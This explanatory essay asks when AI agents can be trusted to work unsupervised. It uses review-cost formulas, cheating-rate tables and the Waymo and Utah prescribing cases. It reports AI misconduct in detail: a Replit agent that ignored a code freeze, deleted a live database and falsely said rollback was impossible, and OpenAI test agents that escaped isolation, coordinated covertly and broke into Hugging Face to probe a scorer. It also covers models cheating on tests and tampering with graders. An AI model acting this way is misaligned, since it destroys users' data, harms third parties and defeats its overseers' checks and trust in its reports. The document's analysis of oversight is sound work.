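# When AI agents will be reliable enough to work unsupervised: what the disagreement is about

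## The three questions in dispute

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions toward a goal, choosing each action based on the result of the previous one. Most agents today run on a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learned to produce text and code from very large amounts of existing writing. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, process refunds and search documents. Researchers, forecasters and the firms that sell agents disagree about how much of that work a person still has to check, and for how long. Some of the disagreement is about facts. The rest arises because people who seem to contradict each other are often answering different questions: how much checking agents need now, whether better models will make checking unnecessary, and whether language models are the right basis for agents at all.

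### What an agent is

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a command line or an email account. It writes a request to use one of them, and ordinary software called the harness carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the loop runs until the goal is met or a stopping condition ends it.

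The harness sits between a request and its effect, so a developer can build in a step where a person approves actions. A written instruction to ask first is weaker. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to pause for confirmation and tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything.

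Not everyone uses "agent" as Willison does. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reports that some customers mean a fully autonomous system that runs for long periods, while others mean something closer to a prescribed workflow. Business people often mean a replacement for a member of staff, which is the usage Willison likes least. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also has something like an employee or intern in mind. A forecast of when agents will work therefore means little unless the forecaster says whether the agent is a loop that issues refunds or a replacement for an employee.

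In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI treat being an agent as a matter of degree that depends partly on how far a system can work with "limited direct supervision". Their definition therefore includes the amount of supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from what the agent is able to do. They describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI), in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while the observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

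### Grades of supervision

Supervision of AI agents can be sorted by when a person checks the work. Under *approval of each action*, the agent does nothing until a person agrees to it. Under *review of the result*, the agent works alone, but a person checks the product before anyone relies on it. Under *watching with the power to interrupt*, a person sees actions as they occur and can stop the next one. A *later audit* finds mistakes after they have taken effect, when it may still be possible to undo them. With *no supervision*, nobody checks the work. From here on, *unsupervised* means that no person approves, reviews or watches an agent's work before its effects occur, so the term covers both later audits and no supervision.

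Shavit and colleagues match the grade of oversight to how easily the user can undo the action. A large, irreversible payment needs approval beforehand. For reversible actions, a ledger to read afterwards may be enough, and it slows the agent far less. Not every product offers the whole range. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and five of them don't let the user easily step in once a query is under way.

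An agent's official grade of autonomy can also differ from its real one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than the policy says. There is good reason to worry about this, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and interrupt more often instead, according to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of another Anthropic study. How much autonomy people give agents seems to depend more on personal habit than on the task. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53 percent of software developers gave agents high autonomy in testing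 and 39 percent in security and compliance work, but the differences between individual developers were much larger than those between activities.

### Reliable enough for what

*Accuracy* is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. *Reliability* is broader. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) divides it into consistency (the same result on a repeat run), robustness (no collapse when the wording or surroundings change), predictability (the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (failures do limited harm). Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their tasks. One always fails on the same recognisable tenth, so its owner can give those tasks to people, but the other fails on a different tenth in every run, so its owner can't tell which tasks to reassign.

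Engineers often count reliability in *nines*, so 99 percent success is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. The US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is nine nines per hour flown. Software that sorts newsletters doesn't need to be that reliable. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the company AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for simple work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting titbits, but that they must be much more reliable for processes a business depends on.

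A short calculation makes the dependence on stakes exact. Let *f* be the agent's failure rate, *L* the loss from one failure, *s* the share of failures that a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of reviewing one task. Without review, the expected loss per task is *f* × *L*. With review, the owner pays *c* and still bears the failures that slip through, so the total is *c* + *f* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper arrangement when

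*f* × *L* × *s* > *c*.

Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of tasks (two nines of reliability), and a reviewer who catches every failure costs 5 dollars a task. If the agent issues refunds and a wrong refund loses 200 dollars, review saves an average of 0.01 × 200 = 2 dollars a task, which is less than it costs. If the same agent sends payments and a wrong payment loses 50,000 dollars, review saves an average of 500 dollars a task. Review stops being worth its cost when the failure rate falls below *c* / (*L* × *s*), where *c* is the cost of review per task, *L* is the loss per failure and *s* is the share of failures the reviewer catches. That threshold is 2.5 percent for the refunds, which this agent already beats, and 0.01 percent for the payments, or one failure in 10,000 (four nines).

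The quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming published this rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) for factories deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of the book's examples. A television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and repairing a set with a bad one cost 30 dollars, so testing made sense only if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. Just 0.015 percent were, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly 18 dollars per television. In a department store, a check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost 500 dollars to correct later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, so checking everything was cheaper. Even when inspecting nothing is cheaper, Deming's rule requires enough checks to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable, which amounts to a later audit.

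An owner can also apply the rule case by case. In the version in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a system sends an answer to a person whenever the estimated chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. Predictability matters here because an agent with trustworthy confidence scores lets its owner pay for review only in doubtful cases.

Each term of the formula presents a difficulty, and the share of errors caught may be the worst. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command, and they caught 13.6 percent of these commands. The figure may not carry over to, say, an accounts department, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic, which sells the agent, was making the case for replacing most prompts with an automated check.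 If a reviewer caught only that share, the 1 percent agent's break-even loss would rise from 500 dollars to about 3,700. On the 50,000-dollar payments, review would still be worthwhile, saving an expected 68 dollars for 5, but it would leave an expected loss of 432 dollars on each payment. The formula only compares review with no review, so it cannot show that either is good enough. The sensible answer here might be a better reviewer, a cap on the amount or no agent. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

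The failure rate is also hard to measure. If an agent's true rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs about 3/*L* clean trials to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below a limit *L*. For a limit of 0.1 percent, Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives about 2,995 clean trials, and more if the trials resemble one another. By the same formula, the test takes 119 clean refunds or nearly 30,000 clean payments. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would pass the refund test only about 30 percent of the time, so its owner would need a longer trial that allows a few failures. Lijo (2026) writes in *Counting the Bandages* that "autonomy is earned by checking." Every one of these trials has to be checked, and a new version of the system needs a fresh evaluation.

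The loss from a mistake can also extend beyond the task. An agent with access to the whole customer database can do more damage than one bad refund. Mistakes can also affect later actions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this to the cost formula. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule for factory inspection. If they do, each additional unreviewed action adds more cost than the one before, so reviewing only some actions can be best. At the spreading rate the paper assumes, an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the review cost should have roughly a fifth of its actions reviewed. Because averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

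### The questions, stated exactly

The *supervision question* is what human checking an agent needs today, given the task and the stakes. The inequality above is a way to answer it one task at a time.

The *gap question* is: does the shortfall in reliability close as models improve, does it need separate work, or is it impossible to close?

The *foundation question* is: are systems built on large language models the wrong starting point for dependable agents?

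Answering the supervision question does not settle the gap question. The payment agent needs a reviewer at a 1 percent failure rate but would not at 0.005 percent, where a 5 dollar review would save only 2.50 dollars. Measuring 1 percent today does not show whether the rate will fall that far. In Goldman's article, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe said that an agent is "like a toddler that needs to be overseen". Toddlers grow up, so his comparison describes supervision now and leaves the gap question open. Another practitioner in the article, the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, made two compatible claims, that most successful agents still need frequent check-ins and that this will change as evaluation methods improve.

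Closing the gap would not end supervision everywhere. People may give better agents bigger jobs, so that each failure does more damage even as failures become rarer. Some reasons for keeping a person involved have nothing to do with failure rates. Shavit and colleagues mention assigning liability and preserving human dignity, and Willison points out that a person, unlike an AI system, can take responsibility for a decision. Progress may also be hard to see from outside. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who judges the risk correctly spends less time checking better drafts. Better AI therefore speeds up the work, but the rate of mistakes reaching the customer stays the same until the AI is good enough that the worker stops checking.

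The foundation question is separate for a similar reason. Even if language models never lead to general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn and do nearly anything a person can, it would still be cheaper to let the refund agent run unsupervised. The inequality has terms for failure rate, loss, catch rate and cost, but none for architecture. Feng and colleagues make the same point about capability, noting that a modest agent can run autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. Conversely, someone can believe that language models are the right foundation and still insist on approving every payment this year.

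An answer to one question can still be evidence about the others. If no improvement could bring language models' failure rate below, say, 0.1 percent, that would settle the gap question for agents built on them. Review would remain worthwhile for the 50,000-dollar payments, whose break-even failure rate is 0.01 percent, and the refunds would be unaffected.

Four positions recur in the debate. Rabanser and colleagues represent the Princeton group. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, in April 2025. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said later that year that the "year of agents" would more likely be a decade, as Willison noted at the time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of language models as a route to machine intelligence.

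| | Supervision question | Gap question | Foundation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton group | Moderate reliability can do if a person approves the output, not if nobody does | Needs separate work | No position |
| *AI 2027* authors | Agents of 2025 are too unreliable to leave alone | Closes within a few years | Language models will serve |
| Karpathy | Agents cannot yet stand in for an employee | Closes over about a decade of work | Sound but incomplete |
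| LeCun | Not the main concern | Better language models will not close it | Wrong starting point |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade is compatible with the Princeton group's call for separate work, since that work could take a decade. The *AI 2027* forecast and LeCun's position cannot both be right.

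## Agents that did damage: the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face break-in

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on the loss that one failure would cause, which an owner has to estimate in advance. Two incidents show how far off that estimate can be. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted its user's live database. In July 2026 several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and datasets. In both cases the agents acted without permission, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect whether better models would help.

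### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. Its agent writes and runs the code and works with the database behind it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, blogged about the service on 12 July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He wanted a front end, the screens people would use, for a database of business contacts. He built the whole app on Replit, including the database, and had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted the database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

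Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", Tom's Hardware reports, though he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. He had also put the project under a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the production database, the live copy with the real data. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

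When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This explanation may be wrong, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible account, whether or not it matches what caused the action. The agent also wrote "I destroyed months of work in seconds", although it and Lemkin had worked together for only nine days.

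The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune's report does not establish whether the agent made the answer up or lacked the information. Either way, a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry also lists fabricated test results and fake data.

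Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on an app would no longer handle live data. It improved its rollback system, which makes a deletion easier to undo, and started work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss the project with the agent without putting the code at risk.

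The separate databases and the planning mode limit what the agent can touch, and the rollback limits how long the damage lasts, but none of these changes made the agent better at obeying instructions. In the terms of the review formula, Replit reduced the loss from a failure but not the failure rate. Lemkin seems to have agreed. He told Fortune that even if he had known then what he had since learned, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

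The fixes still make sense. The freeze failed because nothing in the software enforced it, whereas a permission limit works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But a permission limit blocks only the routes its designers thought of.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

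Some agents got online anyway, and many found ways to exchange messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and made that public the next day.

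Investigators inferred the agents' motive largely from their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were "hyperfocused" on the benchmark and broke in to get its solutions. Five weeks later, METR offered a different interpretation. In its view, the agents had already found a shortcut for producing the flags but expected the automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

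Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were meant to exploit could not be exploited. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198, about a fifth of the test, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded those attempts.

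METR found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. In OpenAI's account, one agent noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part. In Rabanser and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of consistency, because agents in much the same situation behaved in opposite ways.

METR's account of the motive is an informed interpretation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

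OpenAI's response went further than Replit's because it also changed how models are trained. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and tightened their access to the internet. It also began to require automated monitoring of chains of thought in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New exercises train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions on long jobs. In August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, while it gathered evidence that these measures worked.

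### Competence failures and conduct failures

A *competence failure* is harm that an agent causes because it cannot do the task or misjudges a fact. A *conduct failure* is harm that an agent causes by pursuing its task through means it was forbidden to use or should have known to avoid. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a more skilful agent, just as ready to break rules, would have done less harm.

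More skill would probably have prevented the Replit deletion. A better programmer would have worked out why the queries came back empty and known that a rollback existed. But the agent also ran commands during a freeze, which is a matter of conduct rather than skill. At Hugging Face, more skill would have made things worse, since a weaker agent would have stayed stuck inside the test. The agents there made one factual mistake, about how the scorer worked. Correcting it would have removed their reason for this attack, but they would still have been ready to attack for another reason.

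Summer Yue's agent emptied her inbox after losing her instruction to ask first, so the incident counts as a failure of competence. Better handling of long conversations might prevent a repeat, but it would not stop an agent that still has the rule in its context, notes that it is about to break it, and goes ahead.

The two kinds of failure also affect test scores differently. An agent that can't do a task usually fails it, which lowers its score, but an agent that cheats may pass and appear to have an ability it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, where cheating means reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. A firm that chooses its agent by accuracy alone may therefore end up with one that is good at getting round the test.

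### Whether better models need less supervision

Better models should have fewer competence failures almost by definition. For conduct, the best recent evidence is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its "reward hacking" test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, including by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's article.

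| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A developer's newer models tend to behave better than its older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model that Gray Swan tested cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models also break fewer rules on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used.

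Across developers, however, a model's date predicts little about how often it cheats. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated five days apart, and the Google model cheated more than twenty times as often. Capability alone does not explain the differences either. AISI found that all five models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models as 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent. AISI's explanation is that the details of training matter a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and reached a similar view. Their cheating rates ran from 0 to 13.9 percent and varied sharply with the kind of training they received after their initial training on text.

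The most serious incidents came from very capable agents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and into outside companies' systems. This is partly a selection effect, because only a strong hacker can break into a company and developers test their strongest models hardest. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency more than a hundredfold. The same model would therefore probably be less likely to attempt such a break-in in a finished product, although the estimate is OpenAI's own and covers only this kind of attack.

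The review formula can be applied to these rates using the earlier refund desk, where a review costs 5 dollars and a wrong refund loses 200. If cheating were the agent's only way to fail, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8 percent, would lose an average of 1.60 dollars a task, so review would not be worth buying. Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose about 126 dollars a task. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, an average loss of 2.40 to 15.60 dollars, so the review might or might not be worth buying. For the 50,000-dollar payments, every model in the table would need a reviewer.

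An owner also can't simply copy a rate from a tracker. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model with a score of 11 percent, and the next most honest scored 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

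The Hugging Face case shows a deeper problem with the calculation, which assumes that the loss from a failure depends on the task, as it does with a refund. A wrong answer on a test like ExploitGym does almost no harm. The loss fell on another company, and its size depended on what the agents could reach. For conduct failures, then, the loss grows with the agent's skill. If a new model breaks rules half as often but does three times the damage when it does, the expected loss rises by half. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same.

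The claim that better models need less supervision holds if "better" includes better behaved, but a model that is more capable without behaving better may need more supervision.

### Checks that would have helped

We can't calculate a failure rate from the Replit deletion or the Hugging Face break-in, because we don't know how many similar sessions ended without damage. The cases do show which kinds of check on agents can work.

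Reviewing the result would not have helped in either case. Lemkin lost his database before there was a finished product to review, and the result of an ExploitGym task was a test answer, which would have shown no trace of an attack on another company. Requiring approval for each action might have saved Lemkin's database if the software, rather than the agent, had enforced it. Instructions are a weak substitute. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), explicit warnings cut cheating on hacking tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 percent but did not eliminate it.

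People could not have approved every action in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. The remaining option is to monitor agents and be able to interrupt them, and at that speed most of the monitoring has to be automatic. OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That figure is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident.

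An audit needs evidence other than the agent's own account. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought were also a poor guide, often containing no reasoning about the cheating.

### Why the other two questions stay open

The fall from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between two versions of Claude Opus can support either side of the gap question. Someone who expects the gap to close by itself will see a newer model behaving better, while someone on the Princeton side will ask what the developer did to improve it. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's improvement to specific changes in its training data and in how it grades the model during training. That looks like separate work from raising capability, though customers receive both in an ordinary upgrade. A clean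 test would require a developer to raise a model's capability without working on its conduct.

AISI's comparison is the closest thing to that test, and it found no trend, which favours the view that separate work is needed. But it covers only five models from two companies on one kind of task, and it looks only at conduct. Agents may well misread empty queries less often as their general ability improves, though neither incident can show how fast. AISI adds that developers have known about cheating in leading models for more than a year, so training it away may not be easy.

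Language models did the damage in these incidents, but that doesn't clearly count against them on the foundation question, because the behaviour is older than they are. OpenAI illustrates it with a well-known program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program, which was not a language model, scored points by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It made the same kind of mistake because its training rewarded a score that only roughly matched what its designers wanted. A different kind of system that learned from rewards could do the same.

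The tracker's cheating rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, all for systems built on language models, so being built on one does not determine how often an agent cheats. The rates do not show whether any such system can get down to one failure in 10,000, the level at which the 50,000-dollar payments could go out without a reviewer.

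## Where human supervision has been withdrawn: driverless taxis and prescribing in Utah

In two fields, people have stopped checking an AI system's decisions before they take effect, or have a timetable for stopping. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Regulators in Utah have let AI systems prescribe medicine under a schedule that reduces doctors' involvement in stages. Both cases show how much evidence it takes to let a system work unsupervised.

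### How Waymo removed the safety driver

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. For years a trained employee, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel and took over when the software seemed about to make a mistake. In November 2017 the company announced that it was running some cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened rides without a safety driver to the public, in an area of about 50 square miles in the Phoenix suburbs.

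That month Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, only 65,000 of them without a safety driver. Where a safety driver had taken over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise, so that the intervention did not hide the software's mistake. Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, and judged that none would have caused a severe injury.

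Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. Its driverless mileage passed 7 million in October 2023 and reached 271.3 million by June 2026, spread over Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues define in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* as driving without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". A car that meets an uncommon situation can still contact a remote agent, who gives it more information about its surroundings, and Waymo says this is part of what allows it to expand safely. Because the car decides when to ask, nobody approves or reviews its ordinary driving beforehand, so the driving is unsupervised, with help on request. A remote agent can't help if the car is confident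 but wrong, so this arrangement depends on the car recognising when it can't handle a situation, which Rabanser and colleagues call predictability.

There is also a later audit. Federal rules oblige Waymo to report its crashes, including minor ones that human drivers often don't report.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the same areas. By its figures up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count includes every crash, whoever was at fault. The reduction in injuries was much smaller for rear-end crashes (48 percent) than for crashes at intersections (96 percent).

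The advantage has also held as the service grew. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. The small drop to 82 percent since then probably means little, because the comparison method and the mix of cities have changed.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used public crash reports and published the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and the five areas it covers get almost no snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data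 to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive ones.

The comparison has a bigger gap on the question of supervision, because it compares a Waymo with nobody at the wheel to an ordinary car. A company deciding whether to remove a safety driver needs to know how the same Waymo would do with one. A trained person ready to brake might have prevented some of those 180 injury crashes. Perhaps not many, since people watch badly when there is rarely anything to catch, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them. The record shows that the unsupervised car is safer than the alternative most passengers have, but not that a safety driver would no longer help.

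### Prescribing in Utah

Utah's AI office can suspend a state rule for one product for a limited time. On 5 October 2026 it used that power to let Nolla Health, a New York company, issue new prescriptions for acne without a licensed prescriber's decision. An adult with mild to moderate acne photographs their face and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne and picks a treatment based on the score and the patient's health details. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that there are eight medicines, all creams or gels. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, pregnancy and a weakened immune system are among the conditions that rule a patient out.

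A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives 500 patients for the second stage and a weekly sample after it, while HealthDay gives 400 patients and a monthly check of at least 10 percent. In both accounts, supervision in the strict sense ends at patient 101, when prescriptions start going out before a doctor has seen them.

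Utah had already tried a similar schedule for renewing prescriptions. Its January 2026 agreement with Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, puts the number of drugs covered at 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle and a national prescription database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The stages below come from the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

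| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions, 192 drugs | New prescriptions, eight acne creams and gels |
| Doctor approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 (or 500) patients |
| After that | 5 to 10 percent checked monthly | A sample, weekly or monthly |

Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, and a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes results after five months, which also came from cases that doctors had reviewed. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed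 with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was signed, and it argued that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to the staging because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. Nolla met the board before launching, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

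### How many clean cases are enough

These schedules imply a view about how many good results justify stepping back. The clean-trial formula applied earlier to refunds and payments, known as the *rule of three*, makes that view easy to check. Its upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, is the failure rate *f* at which *n* clean cases in a row would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

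Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 100 cases without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, and 500 support only the claim that it is below 0.6 percent. Each additional nine in the success rate requires ten times as many cases, so showing 99.9 percent success takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing 99.999 percent takes about 300,000.

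By that measure, Nolla's first two stages could at best show a failure rate below 0.6 percent, and Doctronic's 1,250 patients a rate below 0.24 percent. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm a bad prescription does. Nolla's chief executive says the likeliest side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. Suppose a bad prescription leads to one visit to a dermatologist, which HealthDay says costs 150 to 300 dollars, and a doctor's review costs 5 dollars, as it did at the refund desk. Review would then save money only if the failure rate were above a threshold between 1.7 and 3.3 percent, and 500 cases without a failure would be more than enough to show that it is lower.

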